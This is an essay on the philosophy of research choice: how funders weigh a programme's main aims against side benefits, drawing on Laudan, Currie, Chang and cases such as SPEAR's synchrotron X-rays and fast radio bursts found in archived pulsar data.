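# Secondary epistemic benefits of research and the choice of research programmes

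## Why scientists must choose what to pursue before they know what works

The secondary epistemic benefits of research are gains in knowledge that come from doing the work rather than from reaching its goal. A team that never finds the particle it was looking for may still build a better detector, and its data may answer someone else's question. These benefits matter because people and money are limited, and scientists do not always learn the most from the line of research most likely to reach its goal.

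Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two programmes on the same virus. One team wants to find out which of a handful of known proteins lets the virus into human cells. Its methods are routine, and it will very probably get its answer but learn little else. The other team wants to simulate an entire infected cell. It will probably fail within the life of the grant, but even to start, it would have to invent new ways of imaging cells and measure many things that nobody has measured before. A funder who looks only at the chance of reaching the stated goal would choose the protein programme, even though the simulation may well produce more new knowledge.

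The funder has to decide before anyone knows whether the simulation will work or what the imaging methods will be good for. In *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, Virmajoki (2023) starts from the same constraint, that science needs resources and so people can start and sustain only a limited number of research programmes. A research programme is a sustained line of work with shared questions, methods and aims, larger than a single study. Virmajoki uses the term more loosely, for any systematic attempt to achieve something, whether a theory, an experimental result or a technology. Backing a programme can commit people for years, so it is harder to undo than choosing a single experiment.

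### Accepting a theory and working on it

Philosophers once thought they had little to say about such choices. Hans Reichenbach (1938) and other logical positivists separated the "context of discovery" (how scientists come up with theories) from the "context of justification" (whether scientists are right to adopt them), and left discovery to historians, sociologists and psychologists. Deciding what to work on doesn't fit neatly into either context. Scientists make that decision before there is a finished theory to test, yet they can make it well or badly and give reasons for it.

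In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished the context of acceptance, in which scientists choose which of several competing theories to treat "as if it were true", from the context of pursuit, in which they decide which theories to work on. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, traces the concept of pursuitworthiness back to this book.

Someone who accepts a theory believes that it gives the best available explanation, that it fits the observations and perhaps that it is at least approximately true. A scientist can pursue a theory without believing any of this, whether to improve it or to use it as a tool on another problem, as chemists did with quantum mechanics. A scientist can even pursue two theories that contradict each other, although accepting both would be hard to defend. *Sins of inquiry* (DiMarco and Khalifa 2022) defines pursuit more as a funder might,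 as allocating resources with the aim of developing scientific tools and ideas.

Laudan's distinction answers a puzzle known as the problem of innovation. A new theory has had less testing than its established rivals, and fewer people have worked out its details. If scientists ought to rely only on theories that meet demanding standards of evidence, it is hard to see how anyone could have a good reason to use a new theory. But if nobody uses it, nobody will collect the evidence that could help it meet those standards. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend complained that people who want a guarantee before they let research begin are asking for something only the research could supply.

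Rachel Laudan and Larry Laudan (1989), in *Dominance and the disunity of method*, argued that neither disagreement nor innovation makes sense if all scientists in a field judge theories by the same standards. They proposed that standards differ from one scientist to another. The distinction between acceptance and pursuit offers another explanation. The same scientist can accept the old theory because it has better evidence, while working on the new one because more remains to be learned from it.

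Fischer rightly insists that the standards for pursuit can't just be a relaxed version of the standards for acceptance. If pursuit only required less support, the established theory would still meet the standard by a wider margin, and scientists would have no reason to prefer the new one. Preferring the new theory requires separate criteria on which a poorly supported theory can score higher than a well-supported one.

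Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, points out that when Copernicus, for example, began to work on a sun-centred astronomy, he would not have rated any existing system above Ptolemy's earth-centred one, since his own did not exist yet. But he judged that astronomers were unlikely to make Ptolemy's system both simpler and more accurate by revising it further, and that he might do better by starting from a different basic idea. Together these judgements gave him a decent reason to spend years finding out what follows if the Earth moves, although neither was a reason to believe that it does.

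Many later sixteenth-century astronomers admired Copernicus for eliminating the equant, an off-centre point that Ptolemy had used to match the planets' observed speeds. Several of them, including Tycho Brahe and a group at Wittenberg, rejected his sun-centred system but tried to use its mathematical techniques in earth-centred ones. The theory's obvious conflict with Aristotle's physics also gave others a problem to solve. Galileo and Giordano Bruno, for instance, worked on theories of motion that would allow for a moving Earth. Lichtenstein concludes that a specific weakness in an otherwise promising approach can attract scientists because it shows them where work is needed. That seems fair, but it depends heavily on the approach being otherwise promising, and people at the time disagreed about whether Copernicus's was.

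Conversely, a theory can be beyond serious doubt but leave scientists little to pursue. Fischer borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nickles, who contrasts David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, a branch of algebra, with Watson and Crick's work on the structure of DNA. Both solved a long-standing problem, but Hilbert's work closed a research programme, while Watson and Crick's opened a new field.

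### What makes a programme worth pursuing

Philosophers call a programme pursuitworthy if its expected gains justify the effort and money it would take. Laudan thought it was always rational to pursue the research tradition (his term for something close to a programme) that is solving problems faster than its rivals. This makes some sense, since a field where researchers are solving problems quickly probably has more easy ones left.

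The test can't guide the choice of new programmes, though, because a programme that nobody has joined has no rate of progress. The first people to join must have had some other reason. Using the test also means assuming that the recent trend will continue, which is what a funder wants to find out. And the test doesn't settle how far back to look. Since physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, their searches for further new particles have turned up nothing conclusive. Particle physics therefore looks stalled if its progress is measured from 2012, but very successful if it is measured over the past century. A funder deciding on a new collider learns little from either measurement about what a more powerful machine would find. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, also criticised the rule, in connection with a dispute over whether it was rational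 to pursue cognitive science.

*The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* (Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, 2012) proposes a more general definition, on which Y's pursuit of X is rational exactly when it helps to achieve some set of goals, Z. The definition looks almost empty, and in a way this is deliberate, since it leaves all the disagreement to how X, Y and Z are specified. X might be a theory, an instrument or a programme. Y might be a single scientist or a whole community, and the answers can differ because a community may badly need a programme that a particular scientist lacks the training to join.

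Z matters most for the funder with the two virus programmes. If Z contains only each programme's stated goal, the funder is asking how likely each team is to succeed. If Z contains any increase in knowledge of viruses and cells, the imaging methods count too, and the ranking of the two programmes may change even though the facts about them have not. So two people who agree about a programme's prospects may still disagree about the programme because they count different goals.

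Fischer uses "epistemic gain" broadly, for any increase or improvement in knowledge. This includes new theories, data, methods and concepts, tested hypotheses, and a better understanding of something already known. Laudan, in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, used "epistemic" only for whatever bears on whether a theory is true, and "cognitive" for other things scientists want from theories, such as breadth. Many by-products of research would not be epistemic in his sense. Fischer's sense suits the choice of programmes better, because a new measuring technique can be very useful to inquiry without being evidence for anything.

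Patent income and cures are practical benefits of research, not epistemic ones. But the two kinds of benefit can be hard to separate. For example, scientists may choose a basic question because its answer would help cancer research, which they care about because they want to cure cancer.

A funder need not count everything that helps people learn. Fischer retells a case from the philosopher Will Fleisher in which Sammy, who works better when she eats sandwiches, must choose between two labs with equally viable theories, one of which is closer to a sandwich shop. She would be more productive at that lab, but Fleisher denies that this is the right kind of reason to prefer its theory. Part of his argument is that the consideration is too small. If Sammy weighs every consideration this slight, she will never finish deciding, and if she weighs only this one, it will get more influence than it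 deserves. Fischer infers that a big enough effect on inquiry would count. By the same reasoning, a by-product of research should sway a decision only if it is substantial. The mere possibility of learning something can't favour one programme over another, because nearly every programme offers it.

### Before and after, alone and against rivals

People who argue about whether research was or is worthwhile often mean different things, and two distinctions clear up a lot of this.

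A judgement made before the work (*ex ante*) concerns what people can reasonably expect from a programme, while one made afterwards (*post hoc*) concerns what it delivered. A programme can fail even though it was reasonable to pursue, or succeed even though it wasn't. Only the *ex ante* judgement can guide the decision or show that it was rational. Past results are evidence for the next such judgement, but limited evidence. As Virmajoki notes, past success doesn't guarantee that a programme will solve new problems, still less that it will do better than an alternative that could be developed with the same money.

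On one sceptical argument, scientists can judge research only afterwards. The philosopher Jamie Shaw, following Feyerabend, points out that scientists assess a proposal against their current beliefs, which successful research may overturn. The right standard would then be a product of the research, so nobody could have it in advance. A University of Turku blog essay that covers much the same ground as Virmajoki's paper, *What Should We Do in Science?*, gives what seems to be the best reply. People pay for expensive fusion experiments because they can tell that the experiments have a good chance of showing whether fusion power will be commercially useful, not because they can predict the answer. Estimating the chance of learning something is easier than predicting what one will learn. The reply is weaker for by-products than for answers to planned questions, because the questions that by-products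 answer may not have occurred to anyone yet.

The other distinction is between an absolute judgement, which is about whether a programme is worth the resources it needs, and a comparative judgement, which is about whether it is a better use of them than the alternatives. A programme can be worth funding in absolute terms and still deserve no money this year because the money would be better spent elsewhere.

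Ranking theories one at a time can be a poor guide to which ones to fund, because a budget may cover more than one. Šešelja and colleagues imagine an evaluator with four theories. T1 and T3 look the most promising, T2 a little less so, and T4 looks bad. T3 would use up the whole budget, while the evaluator could afford T1 and T2 together. Even though T3 ranks above T2, the evaluator may do best to fund T1 and T2 instead of T3.

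Two theories may also be impossible to rank. If T1 does better than T2 on one criterion, T2 does better on another, and neither criterion takes priority, the theories are incomparable. The funder with the virus programmes is in this position. The protein programme is more likely to reach its goal, but the simulation is expected to yield more benefits along the way. Neither programme is better overall until the funder decides how much each of these advantages is worth.

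Scientists can also pursue a programme to different degrees. A six-month pilot of the cell simulation, for example, needs a much weaker case than a ten-year project. *Towards a Richer Model of Man*, an early critique of Laudan, calls it appealing that a scientist might accept an old programme while pursuing a barely tested new one, but argues that Laudan's account should allow for degrees of pursuit.

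### When failure is costly and evidence is thin

A poor choice of programme usually wastes some years and some money. The harm could be far greater in research on catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill enormous numbers of people or do civilisation lasting damage. Because such events are rare or have never happened, scientists have little evidence about what would prevent them, and few chances to try a method, watch it fail and try another. Judging programmes afterwards, which is so helpful in other fields, may happen too late to help here.

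Shaw distinguishes "urgent science", where a practical or moral need sets a deadline (as in vaccine research during a pandemic), from "luxury science", which has no such deadline (as in tests of Hawking's theory of radiation from black holes). He thinks there is a reasoned way to choose among proposals in urgent science, but that in luxury science the choice comes down to taste. He cites studies that compare reviewers' scores with later success, and finds that the scores predict success to some extent over periods of less than five years but not over longer ones.

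Fischer doubts that having a deadline makes the success of research easier to predict. Basic research has deadlines too. If no new collider follows the present one, young physicists will have nothing to train on, and the field may lose the ability to continue. Fischer argues that success is easier to predict when there is a clearly stated need, because people can then define a project and check it step by step. If Fischer is right, some research on catastrophic risks may be as hard to predict as basic physics, despite its deadline, because nobody can yet say precisely what a solution would look like.

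One response is to spread effort across several research programmes. Virmajoki observes that the possibility of a crisis in science, in which an accepted theory breaks down, might justify continuing work on alternatives even if the crisis is improbable. The same reasoning applies reasonably well to catastrophes, because the value of a backup depends on how bad it would be to have none as well as on how likely anyone is to need it. But Virmajoki also notes that if the crisis never comes, the work on backups will have been wasted. By-products could reduce that loss if the backup programmes taught people something useful in the meantime, but they could also increase it by giving a funder an excuse to keep paying for work that does nothing about the danger.

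Urgency alone does not ensure that research has sound methods and aims either. In *Pursuitworthiness in urgent research*, Stojanovic (2023) finds many dubious methods and aims in sustainability science, a field that exists because of pressing problems.

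## What separates a programme's main aim from its side benefits

The funder with the two virus programmes may want to credit the cell simulation programme for its imaging methods as well as for the simulation itself. To do that fairly, the funder has to know which gains depend on the programme's success and which would probably come even if it failed.

Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science then at Cambridge, gave a colloquium talk proposing a way to tell a programme's main aim from its side benefits. Only an undated abstract seems to be public, and a search found no published version.

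### Gains that need success and gains that don't

In Currie's terms, an investigation has primary epistemic value only if it meets its aims. It has secondary epistemic value if simply carrying it out raises the chance of some epistemic good. The protein team produces primary value by finding the protein that lets the virus into cells. The simulation team produces secondary value if it develops a new way of imaging cells, even if the simulation never runs.

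A benefit is secondary if people could get it without the programme meeting its aims. It need not be smaller than the main benefit, and a team can foresee it, plan around it and advertise it in the grant application.

Currie's wording needs a small repair, though. Carrying out a programme also raises the chance that it will meet its aims, since nobody can meet them without trying. So if you read the definition of secondary value literally, it covers the primary gains too. To keep them apart, you have to ask what happens when the programme runs and fails. Write R for running the programme, A for meeting its aims and G for some gain in knowledge. Then G is a side benefit if

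P(G | R and not A) > P(G | not R)

People are more likely to get G if a programme fails than if there is no programme. If failure leaves the chance of G the same as with no programme, the programme can contribute to G only by succeeding.

Many gains are partly a side benefit and partly dependent on the programme achieving its main aim. Suppose a good imaging method has a 10% chance of appearing within ten years if nobody runs the simulation programme, a 40% chance if the programme runs and fails, and an 80% chance if it succeeds. The rise from 10% to 40% is a side benefit. The other 40 percentage points come only with success, so a funder who expects the simulation to fail shouldn't count on them.

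### What fixes the aims

All this assumes that people know what a programme's aims are. Currie thinks it would be unfortunate if scientists' intentions alone determined them, and writes that "there had better be something about the practice itself" that does. The abstract gives no argument for this, but one is easy to supply. If intentions determined a programme's aims, two teams running the same experiments could produce different kinds of value because one hoped for a theory and the other for data. A team could also turn a failure into a success by changing its mind about what it had wanted.

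Currie draws on "operational coherence", an idea from the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang. In *Pragmatism, Perspectivism, and the Historicity of Science*, Chang defines it as a "harmonious fitting-together of actions" that helps people achieve their aims. It can be as simple as coordinating your hands to light a match, or as complex as combining the many technologies and theories behind GPS.

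Coherence in this sense is a property of activities and differs from logical consistency among beliefs. In *Pragmatic Realism*, Chang (2016) explains the difference with Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. Chang suggests taking the image literally, as people fixing a boat, whereas philosophers usually treat the ship as a metaphor for a set of beliefs that support one another. Whether the sailors' repairs are coherent depends on the specific purpose of keeping the boat afloat.

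Chang uses the idea mainly to rethink truth and reality, while Currie wants to use it to identify an investigation's aims. Ian Hacking suggested that we can't make sense of how physicists use electrons in designing experiments unless we are committed to the existence of electrons. Currie asks whether, similarly, some investigations make sense only as attempts to achieve a particular set of aims. If so, those are their aims, whatever the scientists are thinking. Chang comes close to this in a conference abstract about his book *Realism for Realistic People*, where he describes operational coherence as designing activities "so that they make sense as plans for achieving our aims".

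A visitor to the protein team's lab could work out what its experiments are good for without asking anyone what they hope to achieve. The team removes one candidate protein at a time from otherwise identical cells and then exposes the cells to the virus. This is a very good way to find out which protein the virus needs, but it would be a strange way to simulate a cell or develop a drug.

The proposal seems circular, because Chang measures coherence against the aims of the activity, so the visitor needs an aim in mind before judging whether the work is coherent. The proposal can still work, since the visitor can try out several possible aims and see which one makes the best sense of the work, much as an archaeologist guesses what a tool was for. But more than one aim may fit.

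*Probing 'operational coherence' in Hasok Chang's pragmatic realism* (El Mawas 2021) describes a case in which the same activity can serve many further aims. The immediate aim of DNA extraction, which Chang calls its "inherent purpose", is to get DNA out of cell nuclei. But people may want the DNA in order to study a gene, make a vaccine or alter other cells, and nobody can tell which by watching the extraction. Chang calls this further aim the activity's "external function", and it depends on how the extraction fits with other activities in a larger "system of practice". You would have to see what happens to the DNA next to know what it is. Currie's proposal should therefore work better for whole programmes than for single experiments, because a programme includes more of these later steps. It still won't always work, since a programme's results may also serve some larger plan.

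The proposal also has to cope with failure. In his 2016 paper Chang treated coherence and success as nearly the same thing, and that version is no use to Currie, because a failed programme would have no coherence and therefore no aim for it to have missed. Chang's later chapter requires only that the actions be conducive to success. El Mawas illustrates the gap between coherence and success with matches. A gust of wind can put out a match that someone struck perfectly, and lightning can light a match that someone was merely holding. El Mawas thinks this makes coherence a weak sign that scientists are getting things right. For Currie's purpose the gap is welcome, because a programme can be well suited to an aim that it never achieves. (The lightning case suggests another small repair. If a programme's aim comes true by luck, the programme deserves no credit for it, so primary value had better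 require that the work contributed.)

Bad design is a bigger problem. Suppose a team wants to test whether a drug cures an infection, but gives it to every patient and so has nobody to compare them with. The trial is a poor test of the cure but a fairly good way to record how often patients get headaches. Someone who looked only at its structure might wrongly conclude that it was a successful study of headaches. To call a design bad, you have to know what it was for, and you can't learn that from the design alone.

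Chang also relies on intentions, since he defines an epistemic activity as a set of operations that people intend to contribute to knowledge in some way. Dewulf (2026), in *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, argues that coherence, for Chang, depends on how people evaluate their own activities, and that Chang is vague about what limits their freedom to do so. If Dewulf is right, Currie can't use coherence to avoid relying on what scientists think. Dewulf suggests two possible limits, the community and the history of a practice, but finds them hard to reconcile with Chang's broader defence of truth and progress.

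Currie doesn't need that broader defence, so he could accept both limits. A grant proposal, its milestones and the standards of other scientists in the field are all public, and a team can't alter them by changing its mind. The most workable approach is probably to start from the aims people publicly set for the programme, then check the work to see whether they meant them.

### A programme whose members disagree

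Suppose the cell simulation project has forty members. Some want to predict which drugs will stop the infection and would accept any model that does this. Others want to explain how the virus takes over the cell. A few joined mainly because they like building microscopes.

Lusk and Elliott (2024), in *Against global aims for science*, consider several things that might determine the aims of science as a whole, and find no convincing case for a universal aim that constrains the more local ones. Some of their candidates seem more plausible for a single programme, which usually has founders, a budget and a plan. Shared goals can't determine a programme's main aim because its members don't share any, but criteria of success might. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, whatever the players want from the game. Research has no such rulebook, although a programme with agreed milestones comes fairly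 close.

The most promising candidate for the simulation is what the philosopher David Resnik calls a corporate goal. A company can have the goal of maximising profit because of how its managers organised it, even if most employees just want to keep their jobs. Lusk and Elliott doubt that this works for science as a whole, which has no uniform corporate structure. But a programme with one director and one budget does have such a structure, so it could have the goal of explaining infection even if many of its members care more about something else.

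We can tell a programme's main aim from its side benefits by looking at decisions on which its members' aims conflict. If the programme spends two years measuring the speeds of individual reactions, when everyone knows that a cruder model would predict the effects of drugs just as well, its work makes more sense as an attempt to explain rather than predict. If it drops an imaging method as soon as a cheaper one supplies the same data, imaging is only a means. But if it keeps improving its microscopes long after it has enough images for the simulation, better microscopes have become one of its aims.

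Sometimes these decisions won't show which aim is the main one, because the groups have compromised on a plan that partly serves each of them. It then seems best to treat the programme as having more than one aim, and to say which aim you are using when you classify a gain. For example, a model that predicts the effects of drugs without explaining them would be a success for a group that wants predictions and a side benefit for a group that wants explanations.

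Jacoby's *Partitioning Scientific Practice* gives a reason not to treat the groups as separate programmes, each with its own aim. Jacoby objects to Chang's use of scientists' goals to decide where one practice ends and another begins, and proposes looking at whether scientists influence one another's work. By that standard, the modellers and the microscope builders belong together as long as they keep responding to each other's results. This suits a funder, who often can't pay for one group without the other. But the funder can use this standard only to decide who is in the programme, not what the programme is for.

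### Two similar distinctions

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, divide the benefits of pursuing an idea into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. An intrinsic benefit comes directly from the idea if it works out. Their example is a well-supported theory that explains many different phenomena, such as Darwin's theory of evolution. An extrinsic benefit is a by-product of working on the idea, such as a better understanding of a measurement or calculation technique, and doesn't depend on whether the idea succeeds.

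This distinction resembles Currie's, but Duerr and Fischer judge ideas, such as theories and models, and explicitly set experiments aside, while Currie judges investigations. The difference matters for toy models, which scientists know to be grossly simplified, such as Thomas Schelling's model of social segregation. Duerr and Fischer typically class the benefits of toy models as extrinsic, presumably because nobody expects the models to be true. But if someone builds a toy model to see what follows from a few simple assumptions, and finds out, the investigation has met its aim, and Currie would have to count the gain as primary.

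Molinari (2026), in a conference talk on "worthless science", separates a programme's internal aims from its external or collateral ones. The internal aims are the epistemic aims that define the programme. The external aims are objectives that people can meet across disciplines as a by-product of the internal work. Molinari proposes that research is worthless if it has a small community, shares few goals with other scientific communities and has few achievable external aims. Asking whether other fields benefit is reasonable for judging worthlessness in this sense, but the answer doesn't show whether the benefit depends on the programme's success.

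Going by their definitions, the three distinctions sort some gains quite differently:

| Gain | Currie | Duerr and Fischer | Molinari |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toy model shows its builders what they built it to find out | Primary | Usually extrinsic | Internal |
| A failed programme leaves behind a technique that only its own field can use | Secondary | Extrinsic | Not external, since no other field gains |
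| A successful programme's result answers a question in another field | Primary, since it needs success | Unclear, since it is indirect but needs success | External |

Currie's distinction is the most useful of the three for a funder worried that a programme will fail, because it is the only one based on whether the programme itself has to succeed. Molinari's is more useful to someone who wonders whether researchers in a small field are addressing only each other.

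### Cases that are easy to misclassify

A clear negative result can be a primary benefit of an investigation. Suppose the protein team tests all its candidates and shows that the virus doesn't need any of them. If the experiments were sensitive enough to detect a protein the virus needs, the team has answered its question about these candidates, and the gain is primary. Currie's abstract supports this by grouping the benefits of disconfirming a hypothesis with those of confirming it, and contrasting both with by-products.

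By contrast, a programme that is trying to build something has still missed its aim if it proves that its method can't work. For the simulation team, such a proof would be a side benefit.

Duerr and Fischer discuss "no-lose theorems", which are arguments that pursuing an idea guarantees a substantial gain in knowledge whatever the outcome. Their example is the search for the Higgs boson. From the 1980s until the discovery in 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, whether the results confirmed the particle or excluded it.

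The search for the Higgs was meant to find out whether it existed, and either finding it or excluding it would have answered that question. The knowledge from an exclusion would therefore have been primary value rather than a side benefit, even though physicists could have had it if the Higgs didn't exist. So a no-lose argument is about primary value. An exclusion fits awkwardly into Duerr and Fischer's own categories, because it doesn't come from the idea working out, but it isn't independent of whether the idea is right either, since it requires the idea to be wrong. The no-lose guarantee also covers only an experiment that works. If the collider had been too weak or the detectors too noisy to settle the question, physicists would have had only what they learned from building and running the machine, which would have been a side benefit.

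Whether a discovery was a surprise is also a poor guide to whether it was a side benefit. Watson and Crick did not set out to find what biologists later learned in the field they opened, but much of it depended on their getting the structure of DNA right. A funder who expected them to fail could not have counted those later discoveries as compensation.

A programme with several aims can meet some and miss others. If the simulation was meant both to predict the effects of drugs and to explain the infection, but only does the first, its predictions are still primary value, even though the programme as a whole disappointed people. An aim can also belong to one part of a programme. The microscope builders are trying to make a new imaging method, but for the programme that employs them, the method may be only a means. It therefore counts as a side benefit for a funder deciding whether to back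 the whole simulation, though it would be primary value for someone funding the microscopes alone.

The simulation team might also claim, after the simulation has failed, that the project was always about imaging. This is a convenient way to defend a failure, and the best check on it is the programme's history. If the original plan treated imaging as a means, the imaging methods that came out of that plan remain side benefits. If the team then adopts imaging as its aim and reorganises its work around it, later imaging methods will be primary value, but the earlier ones will still be side benefits.

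Finally, a product that someone can sell is a commercial spin-off, and it is a side benefit only if people also learn something. Duerr and Fischer use "spin-offs" differently, for their category of extrinsic benefits, which are gains in knowledge. If a company sells the simulation team's microscope, the income is a commercial spin-off, but the team's new ability to see inside infected cells is an epistemic gain, even if nobody ever writes it down as a theory. This fits Chang's view in *Realism for Realistic People* that knowledge is primarily an ability, which includes having reliable beliefs but goes beyond it.

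### A test for side benefits

To classify a gain from a real programme, you can go through three steps:

1. Write down what the programme was for when people decided to back it. Use its plan and the way it spent its money, and don't rely on what anyone said later.
2. Check that the gain is an epistemic one, and leave out money and products.
3. Imagine that the programme runs and misses every aim on your list. Ask whether people would still be more likely to get the gain than if nobody had run the programme.

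A gain is at least partly a side benefit if the programme would still produce it after failing in its main aim. Otherwise, the gain depends on success.

Imagining in some detail how a programme might fail helps to separate its main aim from its side benefits. If the simulation fails because an infected cell is too complicated to model, the team will probably still have its new imaging methods, so they count as a side benefit. But if the simulation is most likely to fail because nobody can get clear enough images, the methods will probably fail too, and the funder shouldn't treat them as insurance.

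## How research produces knowledge it was not aiming at

Funders need to know how a programme's side benefits would come about before counting on them, because a failure that prevents one kind may not affect another. A programme can produce instruments, data, trained people or ideas that other researchers find useful. Someone working on it may also notice something odd that is unrelated to its question.

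### Instruments that other people can use

In 1972 physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) started up SPEAR, a ring built on a parking lot to collide electrons with positrons. Two physicists who used it won Nobel prizes (Williams, *The ring on the parking lot*, 2003). Electrons give off radiation when their path bends, so the ring also produced strong X-rays. *SLAC marks 40 years of X-ray research* (The Stanford Daily, 2013) reports that X-ray research wasn't part of the original plan and that the radiation was of little use to people studying collisions.

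Synchrotron radiation was very useful to people studying the structure of matter, and in 1974 a small Stanford project began to offer it to them. Hodgson, Doniach and colleagues (2006), in *Early work with synchrotron radiation at Stanford*, describe this as the first time a user facility had supplied such radiation from a storage ring of this energy. The early results included work on the structure of proteins and a technique for measuring distances between neighbouring atoms (EXAFS).

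The X-rays count as a side benefit because the ring would have produced them even if the collisions had revealed nothing new. But they still depended on the physicists keeping the beams circulating.

The X-ray scientists also had to fit in with somebody else's research. *The Parasites* (Hallonsten 2024) describes how they worked "parasitically" for two decades at a site whose main mission was particle physics. The beam energy that suits a collision experiment may not suit an X-ray experiment, and parasitic users can't insist on the energy they need. The project eventually grew into a laboratory with its own accelerator. By then X-ray research was its aim, so a funder who credited particle physics with everything the laboratory later discovered would overstate the side benefits of particle physics.

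### One experiment, several questions

SPEAR served two fields by luck, but scientists often plan for an experiment to address several questions. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, argues that this is a reason to judge the facility and what people do with it, as well as the question it is meant to answer. There are usually several ways to investigate a question, and some of the equipment will also be useful for other questions, including ones that only come up during the work.

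The main example is the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider in a new 91-kilometre tunnel. Physicists would first use it to collide electrons with positrons, and later reuse much of the infrastructure to collide protons. The feasibility study estimates the cost of the facilities rather than the cost of answering each question, which makes sense if the same tunnel is used to study several questions. But the plan covers about 70 years, so physicists would commit money they may later want for questions nobody has thought of yet. Fischer takes no position on whether to build it.

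Some experiments have no specific hypothesis to test. In 1820 Hans Christian Oersted found that a current in a wire moves a nearby compass needle. André-Marie Ampère then placed a needle at different positions around the wire and found that it swings to a right angle with the wire. He had no theory that predicted a rule, so he looked for one. The historian Friedrich Steinle calls this exploratory experimentation, which means varying many conditions to find regularities and form new concepts. As Fischer points out, scientists who explore still have expectations about where to look. Their findings may surprise them, but they aren't a side benefit, because finding such things was the purpose.

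The philosopher Siska De Baerdemaeker distinguishes target-driven experiments from method-driven ones. In a target-driven experiment, scientists know enough about the thing they are studying to choose a method that suits it. In a method-driven experiment, the main reason for the search is a method they already have. Searches for dark matter at the Large Hadron Collider are method-driven, because physicists know too little about dark matter to choose a method to suit it. They ask what dark matter would have to be like for collisions to reveal it, and then look for dark matter of that kind. An instrument left over from one programme can therefore be the reason for starting another.

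A method-driven search that finds nothing rules out only what the method could have detected. An *Annotated bibliography* (2023) of the philosophy of astrophysics adds that such searches make it harder to argue that a result is robust, meaning that different methods support it. One likely reason is that each method relies on its own assumptions about the target, so teams using different methods may not be looking for exactly the same thing.

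### Data that answer a later question

Between May 2000 and August 2001, astronomers used the Parkes radio telescope in Australia to search two small galaxies, the Magellanic Clouds, for pulsars, which are spinning stars that give off regular radio pulses. *A new fast radio burst in the datasets containing the Lorimer burst* (2019) describes how they found 14 and archived their recordings. They had searched for repeating pulses, a good way to find pulsars but not single flashes.

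Maura McLaughlin and Duncan Lorimer later searched the same recordings for bright individual pulses. In *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* (McLaughlin, Lorimer and Bailes, 2024), they recall that the data included known pulsars bright enough to show up one pulse at a time, which they could use to check their search. They also found the first known fast radio burst, a single pulse that matched no known source. Its lower frequencies had arrived later than its higher ones, as happens when radio waves travel through thin gas in space, and the delay was long enough to suggest that the pulse came from far beyond our galaxy.

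For several years nobody found another burst. *Fast Radio Bursts* (2019), a review of the field, recounts that in 2011 astronomers searching the Parkes archives found artificial signals that had a similar delay but probably came from near the telescope. The Lorimer burst might therefore have been artificial too, and more work on the same recording was unlikely to settle the question. In 2013 astronomers reported similar bursts from a newer survey, which was strong evidence that the Lorimer burst was astronomical.

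The old recordings became more valuable once astronomers knew what to look for. The 2019 team used the rate of bursts in the newer survey to predict that the Magellanic data should contain about two bursts, and found a second. *Four New Fast Radio Bursts Discovered in the Parkes 70-cm Pulsar Survey* (2022) reports four more in observations from 1991 to 1994, part of a survey that had originally detected 298 pulsars.

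All of this was possible only because the survey teams kept more than their lists of pulsars. Reanalysis needs the original recordings, in more detail than the first question required, and enough documentation for a stranger to use them. It can also take decades, which is a problem for a funder who wants results from a five-year grant. Fischer reports a similar point about genome databases, which may become useful only years later, in ways that nobody foresaw.

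### People who learn by doing the work

Some of what a team learns never gets into its papers. The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to reproduce the TEA laser, a type of gas laser. According to Fischer's summary, success depended on skills that scientists could learn only by working directly with someone who already had them. So when a programme closes, part of its knowledge is lost unless its people take it elsewhere.

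The engineer Stephen Myers gives experience of this kind, gained from earlier circular colliders, much of the credit for how quickly CERN's LEP collider reached its planned collision rate. LEP used a familiar circular design. The Stanford Linear Collider, its rival around 1989, was the first of its type, and its operators took a long time to make it perform well. But Myers is arguing for building another circular collider, and it's hard to separate the experience of the staff from the advantages of a well-tested design.

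The more specialised a researcher's training is, the fewer places there are to use it, which limits its value as a side benefit. The physicist Patrick Blackett observed in 1933 that experimenters rarely change their technique, because most experiments require a long apprenticeship.

Training is often a replaceable benefit too, meaning one that people would have got anyway from other work. The students on the protein team, for example, would learn routine methods that many laboratories teach, but the microscopists on the cell simulation might learn something that nobody else could teach them. A funder comparing the two programmes should count only the training that people could not get elsewhere.

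### Ideas that outlive their theory

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot tried to determine how much work a steam engine could get from heat. Like many of his contemporaries, he thought heat was a fluid that could not be created or destroyed, and that it drove an engine by flowing from a hot place to a cold one, much as falling water drives a mill. This was wrong, because an engine uses up some of the heat it takes in.

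But Carnot had also imagined an ideal engine, free of friction and able to run in reverse, and argued that no engine working between the same two temperatures could do better. That conclusion survived. In modern terms, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

where the temperatures are measured from absolute zero. An engine running between boiling water and a room at 20°C can convert at most about a fifth of its heat, however well anyone builds it. Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, includes Carnot among the people whose practical work helped to bring about a basic science, in his case thermodynamics.

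Carnot's ideal engine was a primary result of his own investigation of engines, but a side benefit of the programme of explaining heat as a fluid, since people kept using the concept after that programme had failed. Similarly, some astronomers used Copernicus's mathematics while rejecting his claim that the Earth moves, and defenders of string theory hope that its mathematics will be useful even if the theory is rejected.

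To reuse ideas from an old theory, though, someone has to understand it well enough to tell which parts can be saved. Carnot's argument relied partly on the imaginary fluid, and around 1850 Rudolf Clausius had to replace that part with a new principle, that heat doesn't flow from cold to hot unaided.

A good idea can also bring a misleading assumption with it. In Yaqub's account, Paul Ehrlich noticed that dyes stain some bacteria and not others, which led him to think of chemicals that would kill germs selectively. Gerhard Domagk and others later tested dyes as medicines and found some that worked. But the active part was a chemical group called sulfonamide, and the colour was irrelevant, so Ehrlich's idea had sent people looking among dyes for the wrong reason.

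### An accident with nuclear detectors

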